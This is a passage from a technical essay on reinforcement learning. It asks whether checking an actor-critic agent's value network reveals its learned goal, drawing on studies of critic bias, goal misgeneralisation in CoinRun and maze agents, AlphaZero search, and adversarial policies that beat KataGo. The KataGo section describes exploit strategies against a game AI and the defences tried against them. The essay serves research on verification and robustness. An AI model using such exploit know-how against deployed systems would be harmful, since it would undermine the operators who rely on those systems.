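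Suppose engineers resume training in the corridor from the previous section with the coin on the left, and the critic still outputs the values it learned with the coin on the right, of 0.81 in cell 1, 0.9 in cell 2 and 1 in cell 3. At λ = 0, a step left from cell 2 has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and a step right has 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so the update pushes the actor away from the coin. At λ = 1, an episode that goes straight from cell 2 to the coin gives the first step left an advantage of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, while one that goes right and never returns gives the first step right an advantage of −0.9, so the critic's error doesn't distort the comparison between the two steps.

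The critic would also learn from these episodes, so its error would shrink. In the meantime, the actor would go left less often and collect fewer episodes in which it finds the coin. Garcin and colleagues found that critics influence which data an agent collects.

Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise because a biased method may settle on a solution that is not a local optimum, even with unlimited data. Recent theory also depends on the critic's accuracy. The main theorem of *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) assumes that the critic's best possible fit equals V^π exactly. Without that assumption, the error bound gains a term proportional to the square of the critic's error.

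Engineers still accept the bias because the unbiased setting usually scores worse. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, compared the two settings on three simulated robots. They tested PPO and the plain policy gradient, which takes one unclipped policy step per batch of data. With the plain policy gradient, they trained the critic for 100 steps on each batch. The table gives average returns.

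| Algorithm | λ | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 1,965 | 2,528 | 4,489 |
| PPO | 1 | 1,611 | 1,432 | 2,604 |
| Plain policy gradient | 0.95 | 2,602 | 3,458 | 4,929 |
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | 2,323 | 3,124 | 4,381 |

PPO lost over 40% of its return on Walker and HalfCheetah at λ = 1, although its HalfCheetah scores varied widely between runs. The plain policy gradient lost about 10% on each robot. So in practice, PPO's critic is usually more than a baseline, and its errors can change what the actor learns.

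### Actors that follow the critic's slope

DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and its successor TD3 train controllers for continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint. Their critic estimates Q, their actor μ outputs one action for each state, and the update is

∇J = E[∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇μ(s)], evaluated at a = μ(s).

The program computes how the critic's output would change if the action changed slightly, then adjusts the actor so that its action increases that output. SAC works similarly with a randomised policy. Haarnoja and colleagues chose to differentiate through the Q-network because this gives less noisy updates than multiplying scores by returns. Recorded rewards affect the actor only through the critic.

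*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) points out that if SAC's critic overrates every action in a state by the same amount, the actor's update in that state doesn't change. The update depends only on the differences between the actions' estimated values, and these can be small compared with the values themselves. Suppose the actions in some state are worth between 499 and 501. A critic accurate to within 1% could be off by 5 on any of them and rank them in the wrong order, so a certificate of 1% accuracy would not show that the critic had moved the actor toward better actions.

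Kleuker and colleagues tested whether a critic that learns these differences directly would train better actors. It did not, across fourteen tasks and about 27,000 training runs for all the methods they compared. Training the critic on longer stretches of stored experience did produce better actors, mainly in continuous control, even though it biased the critic's targets for the current policy. The bias arose because older policies had produced that experience, and the researchers deliberately left it uncorrected.

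An actor that climbs the critic's estimates also tends to end up where those estimates are too high. Imagine ten actions that are all worth 0, and a critic whose error on each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The critic is right on average, yet its highest estimate is +1 in all but about one case in a thousand. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that DDPG's gradual updates have the same tendency. Their proof compares two actors, each one small step away from the current one. Actor A has followed the slope of the learned critic, and actor B has followed the slope of the true Q^π. It then chains three inequalities:

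1. The critic rates A at least as highly as B, because A moved in the direction that raises the critic's output fastest.
2. The critic rates B at least as highly as B deserves. This is an assumption: on average, the critic must not underrate B.
3. B truly deserves at least as high a rating as A, because B moved in the direction that raises the true value fastest.

So the critic rates A at or above A's true value. Any overestimate then enters the critic's next targets, because they include the critic's own estimate for the actor's next action. A bad action can therefore get a high rating, become more frequent and keep that rating.

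Fujimoto and colleagues also measured the effect by training DDPG on two simulated robots for a million steps and comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes. The critic clearly overestimated returns on both robots. TD3 reduces the problem by training two critics and using the lower estimate in the targets. This can produce underestimates, which the researchers consider less harmful because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so doesn't spread the error.

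Too much caution also causes errors. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a state with two actions whose true returns are 1 and 2. If the method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and the better action is much more uncertain, the worse action gets the higher estimate. Researchers are still refining the correction. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026), for example, derives how large the penalty must be to prevent overestimation.

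In DDPG, TD3 and SAC, training moves the actor towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. The critic's average error on stored data can therefore be misleading, and a verifier needs to test the critic at the actions the trained actor chooses.

Even a perfect critic doesn't guarantee that such an actor chooses well, because following the critic's slope leads to the nearest peak, which may not be the highest. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, studied tasks in which some ranges of action are unsafe or invalid, so the critic's estimates have several peaks. In a restricted version of the inverted pendulum, a pole-balancing task, they show a fully trained TD3 actor stuck on a lower peak of its own critic. The difference in height between that peak and the highest one is the estimated value the actor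 loses in that state by not taking the critic's top-rated action. They address this by training several actors and taking whichever proposed action the critic rates highest.

### An unbiased baseline can still decide where training ends

The baseline proof concerns the average of many possible updates from the same policy. At each step, a training run takes only one of those updates, which changes the policy and therefore which actions the agent tries next. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the baseline can therefore determine which behaviour a run ends with, even though it doesn't change any average update.

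Their main experiments use the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps when the agent tries an action it rarely chooses. In the bandit with rewards 1 and 0, the update to θ is the step size times a factor, which is (1 − b)/p after the agent pulls the better arm and b/(1 − p) after it pulls the worse one. The expected factor is 1 for every baseline b. When p = 1/2, a baseline of 0 gives factors of 2 and 0. A baseline of −1 gives 4 and −2, so whichever arm the agent pulls becomes more likely.

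With the baseline at −1, each pull of the worse arm makes the next one more probable. After an early run of these pulls, the chance of trying the better arm can shrink so fast that the agent never returns to it. Chung and colleagues proved that this happens with positive probability for any fixed negative baseline. They then ran 100 training runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the worse arm rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

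This bandit has an easy cure, since any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 makes every update favour the better arm. The researchers therefore built a harder case with three arms that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy pulls the best arm less than 1% of the time, the middle arm 12% and the worst arm 88%. They ran the natural policy gradient fifteen times with each of four baselines:

- With the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates, some runs ended on the 0.7 arm.
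- With that baseline lowered by 0.5, policies committed quickly, and again some ended on the 0.7 arm.
- With it raised by 0.5, every run ended on the best arm.
- With the true value as the baseline, every run headed for the best arm, though sometimes slowly.

Lowering and raising the baseline by 0.5 produce the same variance, so noise can't explain the difference. The difference depends on which arms give rewards above the baseline. If the baseline is below 0.7, pulling the middle arm makes that arm more likely to be chosen again. If it is between 0.7 and 1, pulling any arm makes the best arm more likely to be chosen.

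Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 near the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. They computed the Q values exactly, so the baseline was the only source of error. When they lowered the baseline by 1, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal.

These results carry over to PPO only in part. For the plain policy gradient, the same paper proves that the two-armed agent eventually reaches the better arm, although in experiments it could stay near the worse one for a long time. PPO also limits the size of its policy updates, and engineers often add a bonus for randomness, which discourages early commitment.

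*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) explains why the true value did well. With V^π of the current policy as the baseline and suitable step sizes, the natural policy gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so the benefit comes from making updates less aggressive. Once the three-armed agent mostly pulls the middle arm, the policy's true value is close to 0.7, so further pulls of that arm barely change the policy, while a rare pull of the best arm still shifts it strongly toward the best arm. If the critic lagged behind and still output 0.1, updates would keep reinforcing the middle arm.

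The paper extends the guarantee to tasks with many states if episodes can start in any of them. An accurate baseline therefore provably helps training, but it has to match the current policy at every update.

### How accurate critics are in practice

Critics have often fallen well short of that. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, whose finding of a 50% value error comes from the simulated robot Walker2d, also compared the noise when using the critic, no baseline, and a far more accurate value function fitted to 5 million samples from the current policy. The accurate function reduced the noise much more than the critic did. At the usual batch size of about 2,000 samples, the critic was only slightly better than no baseline. Even so, agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

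Experiments since that 2018 work have changed the critic to see how the actor responds. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023), the program periodically makes altered copies of the critic and keeps whichever version has the lowest error on recorded data. Marchesini and Amato report average gains in return of 26% for PPO, 29% for DDPG and 19% for TD3, over 25 runs per method on five simulated robots. They also checked the critics against the returns of 1,000 complete episodes and found consistently lower errors.

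The plain policy gradient normally takes one critic step for every policy step and does much worse than PPO. Wang and colleagues trained the critic for longer on each batch. With 50 or more critic steps, the plain policy gradient matched PPO on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah and beat it on Ant and Humanoid, two more complex robots. The gap between predicted and actual return shrank as they added steps, then fluctuated around zero.

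Their explanation is that a small change in a robot's policy can change its true value abruptly, whereas the critic's output changes smoothly with its weights and needs many steps to catch up. They conclude that PPO's advantage over the plain method comes mainly from better value estimates. They still consider clipping useful because it lets PPO take many policy steps on the same data without changing the policy too much. They make no claim about language models.

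Both experiments support the view that better critics train actors that score higher, but they measure score under the training reward and in the training environment. The error Wang and colleagues report is also a signed difference at the start of an episode, so it can be near zero even when large errors cancel out or occur in later states.

### The final critic is not the one that trained the actor

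*Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) tracks a critic's residual while an agent learns to steer. Each policy update changes the equation that the critic has to satisfy, so the residual can jump before falling again as the critic adapts. The final critic closely matches returns measured by simulation, but earlier versions of the critic helped to produce the policy it evaluates.

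PPO never uses its final critic to update the actor. DDPG, TD3 and SAC alternate small updates to the actor and critic, so the final critic resembles the ones just before it. But it may differ greatly from the critics used to update the actor early on, when training could most easily have led to a different policy.

In the three-armed bandit, suppose a low baseline early in training led the agent to settle on the 0.7 arm, and the critic later learned to output 0.7. That critic is exactly right about V^π, so a proof of its accuracy after training would be valid. But the proof would not reveal the earlier baseline error that determined which arm the agent pulls.

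A PPO agent's critic influences the policy only through updates made during training, so a property the critic acquires afterwards cannot affect the policy. For example, engineers could delete the final critic and train a new one until it passed every test they had, without changing any of the actor's weights.

Verifying every critic in the series would be a much stronger check, but it would still not establish how the policy behaves in states the agent never visited. In the corridor, each critic could have been exact in every state the agent did visit. The guarantee for accurate baselines would still not apply with the coin on the left, because no episode started that way. The actor's behaviour there depends on how its network generalises from the other states.

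## Do the actor and the critic learn the same goal?

The actor and the critic both have to generalise from the same experience to states that training never covered. If they generalised alike, a tester could learn about the actor's goal by studying the critic, even though the critic does not help choose actions after training. Langosco and colleagues compared the two networks in CoinRun and found that they had generalised differently.

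### The wall the agent could walk through

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always against a wall at the right-hand end. Getting the coin, going to the wall and moving right therefore all earned the same reward.

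When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, competently pursuing the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. The agent's behaviour shows that it was not trying to reach the coin, but leaves open whether it was heading for the wall or just moving right, because a solid wall would stop it in the same place either way.

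The researchers then averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also measured how strongly each pixel influenced the critic's output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they cautioned that this measurement alone can't rule out some effect of the coin. They concluded that the critic had also misgeneralised, by treating the wall as a sign of reward.

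In the last test, the end wall was permeable. An agent that followed the critic's estimates would stay at the wall, where the estimates were highest, or come back after passing through. The actor reached the wall 114 times, and every time it walked through and kept going right. If those passes were independent, the true rate of passing through and continuing right is above 97% with 95% confidence. In the episode shown in detail, the critic's output peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall.

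The actor's behaviour thus fits "move right", while the critic's output fits "move to the wall". Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on one solution when several fit the data. They conclude that such differences could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true value function.

### Is a high value a goal?

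The experiment shows that this critic's output was a poor guide to what the actor would do at the wall. It is much less clear whether the critic had a goal of its own, because a value estimate is a forecast. *Understanding RL Vision*, which analyses another CoinRun agent, explains that the coin is the only source of reward, so the value function estimates the discounted probability that the agent will complete the level.

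In training, an agent beside the end wall was almost certain to collect the coin within a few steps, while an agent at the start still had enemies and obstacles ahead. The discount factor was 0.999, which reduces the value of a reward 100 steps away by only about 10%. If the critic was accurate on training levels, a steep rise in its output towards the end of a level mostly reflects the dangers the agent has already passed. A high output at the wall means that reward is probably near, as it was in every training level.

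A value forecast can peak in a state that the agent then leaves, without any conflict between the forecast and the agent's behavior. Suppose an agent picks up a one-off reward halfway along a corridor and walks on to the far end. The exact V^π rises until the agent collects the reward, then drops to 0 for the rest of the walk. Reading the peak as the agent's destination assumes that the agent acts greedily on the value function, which PPO's actor does not do.

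The way PPO trains gives the researchers' reading some support. Suppose the critic outputs 9 at the wall and 6 beyond it, with no reward in between. The step through the wall then has δ = 0.999 × 6 − 9 ≈ −3, so an update on that step would make the actor less likely to take it. If training had continued in these levels with the critic frozen, the actor would have tended to learn to stay at the wall. But the actor in the experiment had finished training. If training had continued normally, the critic would have changed too, because reaching the wall no longer earned any reward.

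Training also included nothing like the permeable wall. Every successful training episode ended at the coin, so the critic never learned the value of states beyond the wall. Its value estimates peak at the wall only because they drop beyond it, and the estimates beyond it are extrapolations. Training didn't teach the actor to stop at the wall either, because stopping and continuing earned the same reward. This comparison covers only CoinRun and PPO, and another game or algorithm might give a different result.

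The critic in this experiment was also wrong. When the agent has left the coin behind and keeps heading right, the true V^π at the wall is 0, but the critic's output there was high. Comparing the critic's estimates with actual returns in the new levels would have revealed the error. The experiment therefore didn't show an actor failing alongside a correct critic, which is the case the paper warns about. The paper infers that this can happen because the actor didn't follow an incorrect critic.

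The inference holds for V*, as in the corridor example. It needs a qualification for V^π, because a critic that had learned the true V^π in the new levels would output low values wherever the actor was about to miss the coin, and a tester would notice.

### Later experiments on the same agents

Later papers have repeated or extended the findings about the actor. The four described below did not repeat the comparison with the critic.

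*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes a new agent trained in the same way and tested on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right. The paper attributes the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

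Their remedy used the original reward data and unlabelled images from 50 new levels to produce two candidate reward functions. One bit of human feedback was enough to choose between them. The policy still had to be trained on the chosen function, and after another 100,000 steps the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent hand control to a better-trained one whenever its action probabilities showed unusual uncertainty. The first agent rarely handed over control when it met a coin in the middle of a level, and did so most often at the far right wall. The actor's output therefore responds to reaching the wall, which the description "move right" leaves out.

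They then trained a second policy, directly on the new levels, to decide when to hand over control. Given the game's images, this policy handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the original actor's internal features, it handed over control 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the actor's features don't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, because the second policy might have failed to use information that was there. If they are right, this could help explain why the critic in the original experiment also did not respond to the coin, since it used the same features as its actor.

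*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of about 5,000 test mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Three distances between the mouse's decision point, the cheese and the corner predicted the outcome with 82% accuracy. This actor apparently has at least two goals and switches between them depending on the maze, so there may be no single answer to whether its critic has the same goal.

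About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels out of 128 that track the cheese's position. Changing one of the 32,768 activations often redirected the mouse. In the design Langosco and colleagues describe, these channels also feed the critic. But the experiment measured only the effect on the mouse's moves.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how to test an actor's goal without using a critic. The researchers suspected that some maze policies were pursuing the corner, so they scored those policies with a reward they had never used in training, which gave 1 for reaching the corner. The scores suggested that policies that missed the cheese were still navigating competently to the corner.

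### What each network takes from the same screen

One reason to expect an actor and a critic to generalise differently is that their tasks require different information. Garcin and colleagues measured the information in each network's features, which are the numbers it computes from the screen before its final layers. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if the two are independent.

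They trained agents on the 16 Procgen games, first with the actor and critic sharing features and then with fully separate networks. The table shows how separating the networks changed four measures for PPO.

| What the features reveal | Change in the actor | Change in the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward will follow | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive moments | +23% | −48% |
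| Whether two moments were consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain this pattern with an imaginary assembly line. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. A correct decision earns more than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The actor only has to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject, so two internal states are enough. The critic has to estimate the remaining reward, which depends on how many parts are left in that level.

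Suppose each correct decision earns a reward of 1, with no discounting. With three parts left, a flawless inspector has a value of 3 whether the next part is sound or defective. A critic that kept only the information required to predict value would therefore discard whether the part is defective, which is the one fact the actor's decision depends on. The best policy for an actor limited to the critic's features would be to reject every part, to avoid ending the episode early.

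Garcin and colleagues argue from this that one shared set of features will generally not be optimal for both the actor and the critic. By "optimal" they mean the most compressed features that still allow the best performance, so a large enough shared network could still keep both the defect and the number of remaining parts. In their experiments, however, separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

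Information about the level matters because it allows an agent to memorise. A theorem in the paper bounds the return that the policy loses, on average, when it moves from its n training levels to the full range of levels:

loss ≤ √(2D² × I / n),

where I is the information that the actor's features carry about the training level and D is twice the largest possible value. A 20% drop in I therefore tightens the bound by about 11%. But the theorem assumes that the new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels, so it gives no assurance when someone moves the coin.

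Separating the networks didn't always reduce the level information in the actor. With PPO, the actor's features kept 52% of the available level information after separation, down from 65%. With phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO in which the actor's features also learn to predict values, the share rose from 70% to 76%.

These results show what information each network keeps, which doesn't establish what goal it learned. An actor's features might include the position of a coin that the actor never pursues. The experiments also used ordinary Procgen levels, where the reward had not been moved. The results still make the CoinRun result less surprising, because two networks that keep different information from the same screens could generalise differently.

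### How a separate critic still affects the actor

The 37% rise in the actor's information about future reward needs explaining, because a separated PPO actor no longer trains on values. The critic influences the actor only through the advantages. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. Training on the advantages might make the actor extract more value information from each screen, or it might lead the actor into situations where the screens contain more of it.

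To distinguish the two explanations, they measured the fraction of the screens' value information that the actor's features kept. It was 89.3% with shared features and 90.1% with separate ones, which is not a significant change, but the amount of value information in the screens had risen. For PPO, this supports the second explanation, that the critic influences which experience the agent collects.

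They also gave the critic an extra training task that organises its features by differences in value. In most cases, the agent then collected screens containing more value information. This effect on data collection generally made agents perform worse, and they warn that some tasks that improve a critic's predictions may prevent the policy from becoming optimal. Adding such a task to make a critic easier to verify could therefore harm the actor.

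### Does a shared trunk close the gap?

The layers that an actor and critic share are called the trunk. Moon, Lee and Song (2022) explain in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that sharing is especially common when agents learn from images, because it saves memory and time and lets each part benefit from what the other has learned. But the actor's and critic's objectives can pull the trunk's weights in different directions. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) still describes sharing as typical, but uses separate networks because it studies generalisation.

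The CoinRun experiment is evidence that an actor and critic can learn different goals even when they share a trunk. Its actor and critic shared a convolutional trunk and had separate layers only on top, but they disagreed at the permeable wall.

For example, suppose the shared trunk computes a feature w that is 1 when the agent is next to the end wall and 0 otherwise. The critic's head outputs 6 + 4w, so it predicts 6 away from the wall and 10 next to it. The actor's head also receives w but gives it no weight and always outputs "move right". Leaving jumps aside, both heads could do well in training. Once the agent passes through a permeable wall, w returns to 0 and the critic's output drops from 10 to 6, but the actor keeps moving right.

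PPO's training objective doesn't prevent the actor and critic from learning different goals, because no term in it compares their outputs. In *Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees*, Vaswani, Babanezhad and Kazemi (2023) observe that the critic's usual objective may be poorly correlated with the aim of getting high reward from the actor, and they propose a joint objective for training both. PPO also has no simple check for whether the two agree, because V alone can't rank actions.

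The critic may also generalise badly for reasons specific to it. Moon and colleagues measured whether an update that improves a critic's prediction in one state also improves its predictions in others. As they increased the number of training levels, updates helped less in other states, which suggests that the critic was increasingly memorising individual states. Updating the critic less often and on more data reduced the problem and improved returns on both training and test levels, but this method doesn't require the critic and the actor to agree.

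AlphaZero, which does use its value head after training, has the same weakness. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained it on tic-tac-toe, where they could check every legal position. The policy and value heads shared a trunk, but the training objective again had no term for consistency between them. The agent learned to play optimally, but its value head was badly wrong in some positions, especially those it had rarely or never visited. In one example, the policy head picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. Here the policy was right and the value estimate was wrong, which is the reverse of the case Langosco and colleagues warn about.

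Grupen and colleagues also trained a version that started from random positions and so visited every position. Its value predictions were far more accurate, but its move probabilities still differed greatly from those its values implied. The researchers conclude that accurate values don't guarantee that the policy will agree with them.

Some of that disagreement may come from how they measured it. Every opening move in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw under perfect play, so a perfect value head rates all nine equally. A player that always opens in the centre also plays optimally, yet its divergence in the opening position would be ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The researchers found an average of 1.41 in a larger version of the game, using positions they had selected because AlphaZero's value estimates there were poor. Direct contradictions, such as a winning move where the value head predicts a loss, are therefore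 better evidence of disagreement.

Sometimes choosing training moves from the value head's ratings of the next positions, instead of from the search, cut the divergence by about half in tic-tac-toe. Combined with extra training on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped positions, this reduced the average divergence in the selected positions from 1.41 to 0.33.

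## Does verification tell more when the value network is used for planning?

AlphaZero uses its value head to choose every move, so an error there can change what the agent does. We should therefore learn more about the agent's behavior from verifying this value head than from verifying PPO's critic, which has no influence after training. But AlphaZero's search also depends on a policy prior, and planners such as MuZero and TD-MPC2 depend on a learned model as well. Changing the prior or the model can change an agent's actions even if the verified values stay the same.

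### One AlphaZero move

Before each move, AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. For each move a from each position s in the tree, it stores a visit count N(s, a) and a search value Q(s, a), the average result of the simulations that passed through that move. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes each simulation as follows.

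1. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches a position that is new to the tree or ends the game. The score is Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)), where P is the policy prior, N(s) counts all visits so far to moves from s, and c is a constant.
2. If the game has ended, the program uses its result as the value. Otherwise, the network supplies a value estimate for the new position and a prior over the moves available there.
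3. The program goes back along the path. For each move, it adds 1 to the visit count and includes the new value in the average Q, with the sign adjusted for the player whose turn it was.

After the last simulation, the program divides each move's visits by the total. It then either samples a move from these shares or plays the most visited one, depending on its settings.

The value head influences this choice only indirectly. Its outputs for positions deeper in the tree enter the averages, which affect the scores that determine the visits. The prior enters the scores directly and matters most when a move has few visits.

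As a result, a move with a low prior may get no visits at all. Suppose there are two moves, c is 2, and unvisited moves start with a search value of 0, as in Frankston and Howard's version. If one move has a prior of 99% and a search value that stays at 0.5, the other gets its first visit only after about 810 simulations. A search limited to 800 simulations, as MuZero's is for board games, would never evaluate the position after the second move. Even if that position were a certain win and the value head were provably right about it, the choice of move would be the same.

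### How much the prior counts

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the search is approximately computing. Let q be the list of search values for the available moves and y a possible way to divide the visits among them. The visit shares approximate the y that maximises

q · y − λ_N KL(P, y), with λ_N = c√N / (|A| + N),

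where N is the number of simulations and |A| the number of moves. The first term is the average search value under y. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior: KL(P, y) = Σₐ P(a) log(P(a) / y(a)) is zero when y equals P, and it grows without limit as y(a) approaches zero for any move with a positive prior. As N grows, λ_N shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the values count for more and the prior for less.

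The reason is easier to see if one writes the selection score in terms of visit shares, as q(a) + λ_N P(a) / y(a). The search gives its next visit to the move with the highest score, and that visit raises y(a) and so lowers the score. Over many simulations, the scores therefore approach a common value α. Frankston and Howard point out that this score is also the derivative of the objective with respect to y(a), so the objective reaches its maximum when all the scores are equal. Solving for the shares gives

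y(a) = λ_N P(a) / (α − q(a)),

where α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. If this solution stayed fixed during the search, the actual shares would differ from it by at most (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N). With two moves, that is 0.07 after 12 simulations and almost nothing after 40,000.

For example, suppose the better of two moves has a search value of 0.6 and a prior of 0.1, and the worse one has a search value of 0.5 and a prior of 0.9. With c = 2, the formula gives these results.

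| Simulations | λ_N | Visits to the better move | Most visited move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 12% | The worse one |
| 800 | 0.07 | 45% | The worse one |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 91% | The better one |

The search values are the same in every row, so a proof that they are exact would be equally valid for an agent that picks the worse move and one that picks the better move. The choice changes at about 1,000 simulations, but would change at about 100,000 if the two values differed by only 0.01.

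Grill and colleagues proposed choosing actions from the exact solution instead of the visit counts, because the counts approximate it poorly when simulations are few. Together with similar changes to search and training, this outperformed AlphaZero on Atari games and control tasks. Engineers can change how actions are chosen, and so alter the deployed policy, without changing any of the network's weights.

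The example holds the search values fixed, but they change during a real search. Each one is an average over positions further down the tree, and the prior influences which positions are included. Early in a search, the average for a good move may include many poor continuations, so it can be wrong even if the value head evaluates every position correctly.

### Two ways to beat KataGo

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, combines a policy head, a value head and a search in this way. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries specifically to beat it. The adversaries trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could see its network's output for any position, but not its weights. They beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, so their wins come from weaknesses particular to KataGo.

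The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played from its policy head without search. It steered the game into positions where the policy head passed although the adversary was ahead on points under the scoring rules in use. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Verifying the value head could not have prevented these losses, because the value head was not used to choose the moves. Wang and colleagues stopped the attack with a hard-coded rule that forbids passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games, although neither head had changed.

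With search, accurate values could have helped. Suppose passing has a prior of 90% and leads to a certain loss, valued at −1, while another move leads to a certain win, valued at +1. With c = 2, the formula gives the winning move about three quarters of the visits after eight simulations. KataGo did much worse with eight simulations, losing 88% of games to a version of the adversary that simulated KataGo's search. The win rate doesn't show whether the prior was more extreme than in this example or the values were wrong.

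Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, or visits, per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. The adversary won 82% of games at a million visits per move and 72% at ten million, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

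For most of the game, KataGo typically predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win. That confidence often collapsed only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that KataGo can remain confident many moves after its position has become hopeless.

A correct value head could have prevented many of these losses. At ten million visits with c = 2, λ_N is about 0.0006, so the prior barely affects the choice between moves with clearly different search values. The blunders at that budget must come largely from the search values, which depend on the value head's estimates deeper in the tree. The prior still affects the search there, because those positions get far fewer visits. But if the value head's estimates had reflected the danger to the ring, moves that did not address it would have had low search values.

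The certificate would also have to be about a position's value under perfect play. KataGo's value head instead learns to predict the results of games that KataGo plays against itself. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared self-play results with perfect play and found positions that a player should have lost but went on to win because the opponent missed the winning line. A value head could predict such games correctly and still rate a losing position as winning.

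The same could be true of the ring positions. If KataGo would also overlook the capture when playing as the opponent, a prediction of 99% might be accurate for self-play. A certificate that the value head predicts self-play correctly would then remain valid even though the adversary kept winning. To rule out the attack, the value head would have to be accurate for the best play by both sides, and Go has about 10^172 possible positions.

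Search can also make up for a bad value estimate. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black has to save a group using two rare patterns. The network's value estimates for some positions were badly wrong, perhaps because such patterns were rare in training, but the search gradually corrected the Q values and solved the problem. So a failed check of the value head doesn't prove that the whole agent will choose badly. In most of the games against the second adversary, however, even ten million visits were not enough.

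Under both attacks, KataGo seems to lose because it plays unusual positions badly, not because it pursues something other than winning (goal misgeneralisation). The engineers would therefore have learned more about its skill than about its objective by verifying its value head.

### Is KataGo robust now?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game against the new networks. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against one of these networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

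Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them.

The first defence was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued and grown. A new version of the ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. A different attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids that capture.

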